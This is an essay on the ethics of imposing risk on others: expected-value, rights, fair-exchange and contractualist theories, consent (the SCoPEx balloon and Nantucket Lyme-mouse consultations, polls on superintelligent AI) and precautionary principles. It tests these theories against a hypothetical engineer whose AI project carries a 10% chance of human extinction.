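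Adding up expected deaths ignores who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose to expose the one person. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. On this method, it is also a mistake to accept a slightly higher expected toll to avoid a catastrophe. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies counts as worse than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005.

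Defenders can answer that spreading the risk leads to more deaths. An official who always chose the fairer option in the first example would cause about a hundred more deaths over a thousand such choices. Defenders can also count unfairness as a bad outcome and add it to the sum. That would allow them to spread the risk, but they would have to say how many lives fairness is worth. The sum would also leave out how the risk came about. A person who builds a chemical plant next to a village and a person who fails to protect the village from lightning may leave the villagers with the same chance of death, but only the builder has put them in danger.

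### Rights that give way

Rights theorists start from a person's right not to be put at risk and look for its limits. The simplest limit is a threshold, so that people have a right against risks above a certain probability but not against smaller ones. Nozick thought this arbitrary. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so he saw no reason why imposing a tiny chance of death, which may be worse than losing a pin, should violate none. The threshold could vary with the severity of the harm and the value of the activity, but rights theorists would then have to explain how, and their explanation would probably resemble cost-benefit analysis.

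Thresholds also fail when many small risks add up. If 1,000 factories each expose a town to a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, and the chances are independent, the town faces about a 1% chance of disaster, even though each factory may be well below the threshold. Steigleder makes a similar point about exhaust fumes, which do no noticeable damage from one car but cause disease from millions. A threshold for the engineer's project would therefore have to apply to the total risk, not her share.

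Another approach is to let people infringe a right as long as they pay compensation. For example, a person may damage somebody else's property to save a life, but this still infringes the owner's right. David McCarthy extended this idea to risk. On his view, which Handfield and Pisciotta defend in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, people are liable for imposing a risk, not only for any harm that follows. These payments would be hard to collect. If a death costs $10 million, a driver who exposes a pedestrian to a one-in-a-billion chance of death owes him one cent. Having to calculate and pay such a debt to everyone she passes would stop her from driving as effectively as a ban.

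The driver could instead pay only if she hits somebody. Endörfer argues that compensating the victims of highly beneficial activities is an important part of a compromise between forbidding those activities and leaving the victims to bear the harm themselves. Compulsory car insurance already works roughly like this. Compensation works well for broken legs and dented cars, but money cannot compensate a person who has died, so it does not explain why people may expose others to a risk of death.

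Steigleder's own theory relies on control. He thinks people may generally impose some risks because banning them would restrict freedom too much. These include risks of minor or fully compensable harm, such as spilling coffee on a borrowed but replaceable book. They also include risks of killing individuals, if the person acting takes precautions that make her sufficiently certain it won't happen. Careful driving is permissible because an attentive driver can avoid pedestrians who follow the rules. He thinks imposing any other risk is wrong unless the people affected consent, a more important right is at stake, or it is the only way to prevent a greater risk.

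Control connects what the driver may do with what the pedestrian can do to stay safe. This gives the "sufficiently certain" threshold a purpose that a bare number lacks, though a critic might say that it is still just another probability threshold and that careful drivers sometimes kill people. Steigleder does not extend the general permission to catastrophic risks, which he says need a special justification even if they look controllable.

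### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Neighbors may drive past each other's houses, for example, because the permission is mutual. In a modern society, people also have to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who lives near a railway might accept its dangers in return for cheaper food and a hospital that other people's risky work helps to supply.

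This theory handles distribution better than expected value does. If a chemical plant endangers a village, the villagers themselves must be better off under the system, and large profits for distant shareholders cannot make up for the danger. Steigleder doubts that reciprocity can ensure this. Pedestrians and cyclists who never drive do not impose similar risks on drivers, and if the exchange covers every kind of risk, it is hard to tell whether it balances.

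Hansson's defenders can reply that people who do not drive still depend on ambulances and deliveries, and that the test applies to the whole system rather than to each journey. This is partly right, but almost everyone benefits from industrial society as a whole, so a company could use the same argument to excuse almost any hazard by citing refrigerators and antibiotics. To prevent this, one should also ask whether the villagers would be better off with the rest of the system but without the plant.

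### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of the view, held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains that each person may object to a principle because of what it does to her, but may not add other people's burdens to her own. Rejecting a principle is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good, but it leaves open whether a person's complaint concerns the chance that she will suffer or the suffering itself.

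Johann Frick's vaccination case shows how much this matters. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines, and there is time to produce only one. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, independently of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that death counts as a burden of 100 and a paralysed leg as 10.

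| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result for the million children | All live with a paralysed leg | About 999,000 unharmed, about 1,000 dead |
| Each child's prospects | Certain paralysis of a leg | 1 in 1,000 chance of death |
| Strongest objection *ex ante* | 10 | 0.1 |
| Strongest objection *ex post* | 10 | 100 |

*Ex ante* contractualists judge each child's prospects before the outcome is known. A death with a probability of 1 in 1,000 then counts as 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, and they choose Vaccine 2, as most parents would. *Ex post* contractualists compare what happens to the children in the end. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so they have to choose Vaccine 1. This raises the problem of paralysis again, because the same reasoning seems to commit them to forbidding aviation and bridge building, in which some people die and most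 of the others gain much less than a life.

*Ex ante* contractualism also has awkward consequences. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains a mine. It will certainly injure one of them unless you go out and remove it, which would give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, so his objection to your staying in bed has a weight of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, compared with 1 for your objection to going out. *Ex ante* contractualism therefore permits you to stay in bed. Moreau objects that you already know somebody will be seriously injured, and that not knowing who is no reason to count the injury at a hundredth of its weight.

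Frick answers by imagining the same choice of vaccines for a single child, Clara. Choosing Vaccine 2 for her would be sensible, and if she died, she would have no complaint about the choice. He argues that it would be strange if a child with exactly the same prospects had a complaint merely because 999,999 others also received the vaccine.

Scanlon originally rejected the *ex ante* view for another reason. The view seems to allow a policy of choosing a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, since everyone's prospects might improve if the experiments advanced medicine quickly enough. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and that when the doctors strap down an unwilling subject, they can no longer justify it to her by saying that she will probably benefit.

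Other contractualists have looked for alternatives. *The Luckless and the Doomed*, by Sune Holm, argues that the *ex post* view remains viable despite Frick's criticism. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what people know. This would help the labourers if the victim's path across the field were already settled, because his objective chance of injury would be close to 100%. It would be less helpful to someone deciding what to do, because they often can't discover the objective risk.

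Suikkanen tries to combine the two main views. He judges outcomes *ex post* but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harm they suffered. He includes risks because the people a drunk driver narrowly misses can still object to what he did. In the vaccination case, a child with a paralysed leg can object to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies can object to her death and to having faced a small risk of it.

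With the burdens used above, this leads to Vaccine 2 only if a complaint about a risk counts more than nine times as much as the expected burden. Suikkanen does not say how much such a complaint should count. He points out that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be plausible. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means nobody can use it to decide a new case without already having a good idea of the answer.

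### When everyone shares the risk

Most of these theories were developed from cases in which a few people die and many benefit. With extinction, either everyone dies or no one does, which changes the arguments in several ways.

As a result, the two forms of contractualism differ less here. Moreau's argument depends on knowing that somebody will be injured, but the engineer does not know this, because there is a 90% chance that the project will kill nobody. An *ex post* contractualist who discounts complaints only by the chance that there will be any victims would discount them to 10%, just as an *ex ante* contractualist would discount each person's complaint. Sharing the risk equally also removes the objection that a few people carry the danger for the rest, although it does not ensure that everyone shares the benefits.

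The risk also does not average out. Someone who lives among drivers, builders and airlines faces thousands of small risks, mostly independent, and can expect to gain from the whole set. Insurers can predict the number of accidents and collect enough money to pay for them. A gamble on extinction cannot be repeated after a loss, so later good results cannot make up for a bad one. A defender of expected value may reply that a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths is terrible enough without repetition, and that the theory never depended on repetition. But the earlier argument that fair choices lead to more deaths in the long run is weak when there may be no long run. A separate question is whether a single gamble on this scale calls for extra caution, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome almost regardless of what else is lost.

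Since extinction would leave nobody to compensate, any payment would have to come beforehand. At only $1 million per death, compensation for a 10% risk comes to $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, roughly seven times the world's annual output. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues instead that it is wrong to risk damage beyond what people could realistically repair. But a single death is also beyond repair, so the principle would bring back the problem of paralysis unless it also took account of scale.

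Finally, the engineer would die too. This is some evidence that she sincerely thinks the risk is worth taking, and it distinguishes her from a factory owner who avoids his own smoke by living upwind. But sharing the risk does not give her permission to impose it on others. A drunk driver also risks his own life, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk he chose to take. The engineer may also be better paid for taking the risk than the people who share it with her.

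### The engineer's 10%

A 10% chance of death within ten years is about 1% a year. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public, and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The risk from the engineer's project is about 100 times the public limit, and after three more years of safety research it would still be about 50 times that limit.

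Even this comparison is generous, because the regulator had in mind plants that endanger people nearby, and its limit concerns the risk to one person. If a technology exposed all 8 billion people to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year. The limit is a policy, not a moral theory, so someone could argue for a higher one when the benefits are exceptional, but they would have to justify a limit a hundred times as high.

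The expected value of building the technology now depends on the alternative. Compared with never building it, building now saves lives on balance only if a working version would save more than about 890 million people, because a 90% chance of saving that many offsets a 10% chance of killing 8 billion. Building now does worse than waiting three years, even on the very generous assumption that a working version would prevent every death from any cause. About 60 million people die each year, so waiting would allow about 180 million deaths. It would also leave a 5% chance of killing the remaining 7.8 billion people, or about 390 million expected deaths. The total is about 570 million, compared with 800 million for building now. Waiting looks better still if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent. To defend building now, the engineer would also have to argue that waiting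 would not actually halve the risk, perhaps because a rival would build the technology first.

Rights theories are harder to satisfy. A threshold high enough to allow the project's 10% chance of death would also allow Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver. On Steigleder's theory, the benefits of a working technology would not justify the risk by themselves, because people may not permanently endanger some in order to improve the opportunities of others. The engineer would have to show that people face an even greater danger without the project, that only a risky project can reduce it, and that everyone's rights are better protected as a result. Wanting to finish before a rival would not meet these conditions, though the rival's recklessness might.

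On Hansson's theory, each person must be better off, and people differ greatly in what they stand to gain. A healthy child who can expect 70 more years would lose seven of them, on average, to an immediate 10% risk of death. The gamble improves her life expectancy only if a working technology would add nearly eight years to her life. For a patient with one year left, about six extra weeks would be enough. So a technology that cured a few rare diseases could be a good bet for the patient and a very bad one for the child. The system would also have to be fair, and it would not be if the builders kept most of the gains.

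Surprisingly, *ex ante* contractualism may favor building the technology now, even though waiting would avoid hundreds of millions of expected deaths. The theory compares each person's complaint separately instead of adding complaints up. Suppose the patient will die during the three years of research, but the technology would cure him if it came now. Waiting deprives him of almost his whole future, while building now raises everyone else's risk by only five percentage points, so his complaint may be the strongest.

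Frick found the same pattern in a case about miners. Gareth is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce each of his colleagues' risk of dying in a later accident from 3% to 1%. If he has 100 colleagues, that would save about two lives, and many people would rescue Gareth instead. If he has a million, it would save about 20,000, but on the *ex ante* view Gareth still has the strongest complaint. Frick concluded that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that the well-being of large numbers of people can outweigh what we owe to one person.

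His conclusion is even more convincing in the engineer's case, where the numbers are far larger. The patient's position is also weaker than Gareth's, because curing the patient early means putting other people in danger, whereas rescuing Gareth means failing to prevent some later accidents. A contractualist could therefore permit the project only by showing that each person's prospects are good enough and that waiting would be worse for somebody in a way that others must accept.

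Some people think these arguments give too much weight to the fact that the risk falls on others. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that we should develop artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what human minds can do, even at a substantial risk of extinction. He points out that people endanger others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, so risking other people's deaths cannot by itself make an action wrong. He is right about this, as the problem of paralysis shows. He also claims that anyone who argues about which probabilities are acceptable has already accepted consequentialism. This does not follow, since Hansson and Steigleder both consider how large a risk is, but also who benefits, who has control and whether anyone could have avoided the danger.

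Decker's other argument is that everyone alive will die anyway unless such an AI finds a way to prevent it, so extinction would only change when they die. If he is right about what the technology could do, this is a powerful reason to build it eventually, but a much weaker reason not to wait. The calculation above already assumed that a working technology would end all death, and waiting three years still gave the better result. Decker accepts that some safety is worth having. He also believes that everyone now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but he offers no evidence for this, and the engineer's technology promises only to save many lives.

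## Deciding whether the people exposed have agreed

If all 8 billion people at risk had agreed to the engineer's project, most objections about rights and fairness would disappear. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. It allows a surgeon to cut a patient open, and it allows boxers to hit each other in ways that would count as assault in the street. Consent does not make surgery any safer, but if a patient who agreed to it knew the odds and dies despite competent surgery, the surgeon has not wronged her.

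Consent has this effect only if it is valid. The patient has to know roughly what the surgeon will do and how likely it is to go wrong. She also needs a real alternative. A miner who must accept a dangerous shift or let his children go hungry doesn't have one, even if nobody threatens him. Finally, she must be free to refuse, unlike a conscript who would go to prison for saying no.

Häggström compares AI development to a taxi ride. You are with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you decline. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Far more was at stake than in the taxi, nobody could give Altman a reliable probability of disaster,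 and he had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. He is right about the missing probability, and about the missing permission, since the driver at least asked his passengers and they could say no. The higher stakes are a less clear reason for restraint, because they include the good that AI might do as well as the lives it might end, just as a passenger having a heart attack might want the driver to jump.

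### Asking everyone, or assuming they agree

The most literal way to get consent is to ask everyone and go ahead only if nobody refuses, though infants could not answer. This rule also brings back the problem of paralysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of "a society of stalemates". For a global risk, the rule would block even an overwhelmingly popular project. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, eight would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%.

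Hansson, whose fair-exchange theory allows some risks without individual consent, argues that a rule should not be called "informed consent" if people cannot opt out. Häggström accepts this and concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. Giving each person a veto also favours whatever happens when people fail to agree. If delaying a project to develop a cure required everyone's consent, a single patient could force it to go ahead.

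Another suggestion is that people tacitly consent to a product's risks by using it, as someone who boards a plane accepts the ordinary risks of flying. But the engineer's technology could kill a farmer who has never used it, and a customer who cancelled her account would be no safer. In 1748 David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

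A third suggestion is *hypothetical consent*, meaning that people would agree if someone asked them. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, which is reasonable because they can't ask her and she almost certainly wants to live. Most of the people the engineer endangers are conscious, and they would not all give the same answer.

### The child and the patient

Waiting three years for safety research would cut a healthy child's risk from the project from 10% to 5%. She has very little chance of dying from anything else in that time, so she loses almost nothing by waiting. A patient with a 10% chance of dying each year from his disease has a 1 − 0.9³ chance, or about 27%, of dying during the delay.

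The table shows each person's chance of being alive in three years, just after the later launch date. It assumes that any catastrophe or cure comes immediately after launch, and it ignores the child's tiny risk of dying from other causes.

| Person | Build now | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 90% | 95% |
| Patient, if the technology would cure him | 90% | 69% |
| Patient, if it would not cure him | 66% | 69% |

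The child would choose to wait. The patient would choose speed if he expected a cure, because waiting would leave him only about a 69% chance (0.9³ × 0.95) of surviving both the delay and the launch. Without a cure, he would also do better to wait. On these figures, speed improves a person's chances only if her yearly risk of dying from something the technology would cure is above about 1.8%. In rich countries, the yearly risk of death from all causes usually passes that level between the mid-sixties and the early seventies. So even if the technology cured everything, only older people would improve their own chances by choosing speed, and many grandparents would put their grandchildren's safety first.

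John Harsanyi and John Rawls tried to make hypothetical agreement unanimous by removing the knowledge that divides people. Both imagined citizens choosing a social order before they know their own position in it. Harsanyi's citizens know what share of the population will be in each position, and they choose the order with the highest expected utility. Rawls's citizens have no probabilities, so they choose the order in which the worst position is as good as possible.

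In a world made up only of such children and curable patients, the two methods can give opposite answers. If only survival counts, Harsanyi's citizens would wait unless patients made up more than about 19% of the population. Rawls's citizens would compare the worst chance of survival under each option, which is 69% for a patient who has to wait and 90% for everyone if the project goes ahead now. They would build now even if there were only one patient for every million children, and *ex ante* contractualism might support the same choice.

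Rawls designed his method for choosing the principles of a whole society, so using it to judge a single gamble goes beyond its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether either thought experiment helps with real risks, because not knowing what a technology will do is different from not knowing who one is. In any case, an imaginary citizen's agreement does not count as agreement from a real child who would have refused.

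### Consent through government

Häggström thinks companies need collective consent from the population before going ahead, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met. The issue has since become more prominent. Days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

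A vote is a fair way to decide about a risk nobody can opt out of, as with speed limits or the treatment of drinking water. But it does not mean that each person has consented, because the losing side still bears the risk. A majority also has no right to force a minority to play Russian roulette, so some limits on acceptable risk have to come from something other than a vote.

A more serious problem is that the risk crosses borders. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a vote in the United States could not authorise a risk to the other 96%. A treaty would cover more people, although many of the governments signing it would not be democratic. A company has even less authority if its government has simply not forbidden the project. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

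### People not yet born

No government can ask people who do not exist yet whether they accept a risk. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate, based on cautious assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. At a 10% risk of extinction, counting them raises the expected loss from 800 million lives to a million billion. Häggström has some sympathy with the argument for counting future people but now considers it an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

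Future people create a different problem for consent. Parents can agree to surgery for a child who cannot agree herself, and she can object to their decision when she grows up. But if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so none of them can object. Some philosophers conclude that extinction does not wrong these people, while others think that losing all later lives is terrible even if it is a loss for nobody.

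Delay raises a related difficulty, which Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Delaying the technology by three years would change when many couples meet and conceive, so eventually almost everyone born would be a different person. Someone born in 2150 could hardly complain that the delay had made her worse off, because without it she would probably not exist. Duties to future generations therefore cannot rest on their consent, real or imagined, and need another basis, such as Jonas's rule against endangering the continuation of humanity.

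### The balloon over Kiruna

Scientists have sometimes tried to consult the people affected by their work, or faced protests because they did not. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. Frank Keutsch, a chemist, and David Keith, a physicist, planned to release a small amount of particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. Before that, they wanted to test the balloon's steering and communications near Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. The Keutsch Group said that this test flight would release no particles and that an estimated 300 or more balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019.

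Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Saami learned of the flight from an indigenous environmental network campaigning against geoengineering, not from the researchers. In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. In their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they objected that the project had arranged the flight, as far as they knew, without consulting the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish scientists. Harvard had appointed the committee, and almost all its members lived in the United States.

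The letter also opposed the research as a whole. A sudden stop could cause rapid warming once countries relied on such particles, and the signatories thought nobody should develop the technology without "full, global consensus". The research team had complained that other fields did not have to settle such questions before doing experiments. The signatories replied that the exceptional risks justified treating this research differently.

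The Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard jointly called off the flight at the end of March (Saami Council, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices*). The Keutsch Group agreed to suspend test flights in Sweden until the SCoPEx Advisory Committee had consulted the public there, including indigenous people. In late 2023 the team told the committee that it intended to suspend the whole project, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended. The committee (2024) recommended that any future flight begin with thorough consultation of the communities near the launch site. Keith told Frumkin and Peng that critical press coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to proceed, and that the experiment "got blown out of proportion" (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*).

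Keith had a point if the only question was the danger from one balloon, but the signatories were objecting to the programme it served. People can agree to each harmless step without agreeing to the result, which also matters to an engineer whose daily work endangers nobody. The signatories' demand for global consensus has the same weakness as any universal veto, because it would let a single country block research that might protect people elsewhere from extreme heat.

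It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes an experiment that added nutrients to the ocean off British Columbia. One of two local councils of the Haida, an indigenous people, approved it, but many Haida said the council did not represent them. By contrast, a test of cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef went ahead with the consent of the local indigenous organisation, which sent an observer.

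### Two islands and their mice

The biologist Kevin Esvelt started consulting the public much earlier. His team at MIT wants to reduce Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, by releasing mice that inherit immunity to it. Ticks pick up the bacteria from mice and pass them to people. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes how the scientists presented several designs before starting any laboratory work. In June 2016 they spoke to about 30 people at a Nantucket Board of Health meeting. The next month they met health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and then about 100 residents and visitors at a library there.

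The scientists asked for an informal show of hands on some of the choices. People strongly preferred mice that would resist both the disease and the ticks. Later conversations suggested that a smaller majority wanted to use only DNA from the same species of mouse. That preference ruled out a local *gene drive*, a genetic system that makes offspring more likely to inherit a change and so helps it spread. The team had already promised never to build a self-propagating drive, which would probably have reached mice on the mainland.

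The roughly 130 people at the public meetings chose to attend, so they are not a representative sample, and the scientists who ran the meetings also wrote the account of them. But the audience influenced the design, and residents can still refuse. In WGBH's *To Fight Lyme Disease, MIT Researchers Look To White-Footed Mice* (2017), Esvelt said the project would not go ahead if both islands said no. MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme* explains that a release on Nantucket would need approval from the island's Town Meeting, where residents vote in person. The chairman of the health board thought it would be unfair for the board to decide alone.

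In 2017 the team hoped to release mice as early as 2024, but in October 2024 it told islanders that it had produced its first Lyme-resistant mouse (Graziadei, 2024, *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*). Before any release on Nantucket, the team plans a trial, which needs federal approval, on a small private island. In June 2026, *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (FOX 5 Atlanta, 2026) still described the project as something researchers were exploring.

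Even here, Buchthal and colleagues call the decision a matter of "civic governance rather than informed consent", because no islander could opt out of living among the mice. Summer visitors, who multiply the population by ten, can't vote unless they become permanent residents. The arrangement is still defensible for two reasons that would not apply to the engineer's technology. The sea should keep most of the effects on the islands, and the scientists think they could reverse the change by trapping the mice and bringing back wild ones.

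### What the public has said about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. The second condition makes public agreement necessary even if scientists think the technology is safe. The statement does not specify which public has to agree, or how large a majority would be enough.

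The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults, giving them short descriptions of the main terms. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). The institute is a campaign group, so its poll calls for some caution, but other pollsters have since found similar unease. In February 2026, 63% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

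In a poll for Politico, the firm Public First came closer to asking people about a trade-off. The poll ran online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after the warnings from Anthropic staff. The figures come from *Most Americans Think the Risk of AI Destroying Humanity Is Real* (Sputnik, 2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state news agency. Of those polled, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. The poll also found that 48% supported pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits.

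Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Most wanted more caution, with 47% choosing slowing down and 30% choosing stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In a separate question, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

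Americans are less worried when asked about AI in general. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. Someone who disagreed could still oppose superhuman AI.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that everyone would agree if asked. They also suggest that companies would find it hard to obtain informed consent, because people would need to believe what the companies told them about the risk, and 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The results cover only one country, and they do not show how many people would accept a 10% chance of extinction for a particular benefit, or wait three years to halve that chance.

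### Technologies that nobody voted on

People usually get a say over a technology only after it exists. Nobody held a referendum on electricity, cars or the internet, and a common argument is that a society that required one might have missed most of modern medicine. Some technologies have been put to a vote, though. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a nuclear power station that their government had already built. Getting a say afterwards has often been good enough. Early cars killed some people, for example, but society could then introduce speed limits and driving tests. That approach could fail for a technology that might kill everyone on its first serious failure, because nobody might be left to regulate it.

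Voting does not guarantee a good decision either. CBS News' *Genetically engineered mice could take the bite out of Lyme disease* traces Nantucket's tick problem to 1926, when the community voted to import two female deer as company for a lone buck. The herd grew, and so did the number of ticks. The voters had a real alternative and were free to refuse, but they did not know what they were agreeing to.

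A stronger reply is that refusing a technology also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. The patient did not consent to three more years of illness. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues along these lines. Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A lack of consent therefore cannot be enough to forbid a project, since the alternative may lack it too. The reply is more persuasive against a permanent ban than against a delay, after which people could still choose to build the technology.

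Aaronson's figure does not help the engineer, because the project's risk would exceed it even after three years of safety research. One person's willingness to accept a 2% risk also cannot commit anybody else. Häggström adds that the risks accumulate if companies apply such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out by the 35th, and agreeing to the first release would not mean agreeing to the other 34.

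## Deciding how much caution is called for

Aaronson's 2% is one person's view of how much risk is too much. Governments have looked for a more general answer in the *precautionary principle*, a family of principles under which people should guard against serious harm even without proof that it will happen. Some versions would barely affect the engineer's project, and others would stop it.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions

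In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a mild version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread Conference. Under it, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the burden of proof lies with "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The decision should also be open and democratic, include the people at risk, and consider doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives both texts.

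The Rio version rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone can therefore take no precautions at all and still comply, as long as she doesn't give that reason. The engineer's employer could say that precautions cost too much. Under the Wingspread version, the company would have to make the case for safety before going ahead, much as Häggström proposed for new AI models. It could hardly do so while its own engineers put the chance of extinction at 10%.

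Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread version is vague about how much evidence turns a worry into a threat, who pays for the precautions, and how much precaution is enough. They consider amending it to require precautions from anyone who carries out or contributes to a risky activity. This would cover the engineer, but it might also cover shoppers who buy genetically modified food. "Precaution" is also ambiguous. It could mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage, or preparing to repair it afterwards. A chemical company can choose among all of these, but the engineer's company has to rely on preventing an extinction because nobody could repair anything after one.

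Jonas wanted people to give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of success, but Turner and Hartzell note that he did not say how much more. People also risk counting caution twice. If the engineer raised her estimate from 10% to 20% because the stakes are so high, and then multiplied it by 8 billion lives, she would count the stakes once in the probability and again in the number of deaths. Douglas's rule that values must not replace evidence would prevent this mistake.

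### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle precise by using *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A person can apply it without knowing any probabilities, as long as she can rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a table like this one to show why maximin fails as a general rule.

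| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Anyone who follows maximin must choose option A, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Suppose she then learns that scenario 1 has a probability of 99%. Option B is now worth 14.9 on average and option A only 6.99, but she must still choose A, because maximin does not use probabilities.

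The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defended maximin only under conditions he adapted from Rawls. One is that nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure. The engineer's 10% arguably meets this condition, since it is an opinion and other experts' estimates differ widely. But she also believes that three years of research would halve the risk. If she trusts that comparison enough to act on it, she knows too much about the probabilities to ignore them.

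Gardiner also requires that the feared outcomes be realistic. Hopster writes that people should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", and the philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Newport would say that uncontrollable AI fails this requirement. The engineer cannot say the same of her own project, because she thinks the danger is real. Another condition is that the options maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, which is easily met if one of them could kill everyone.

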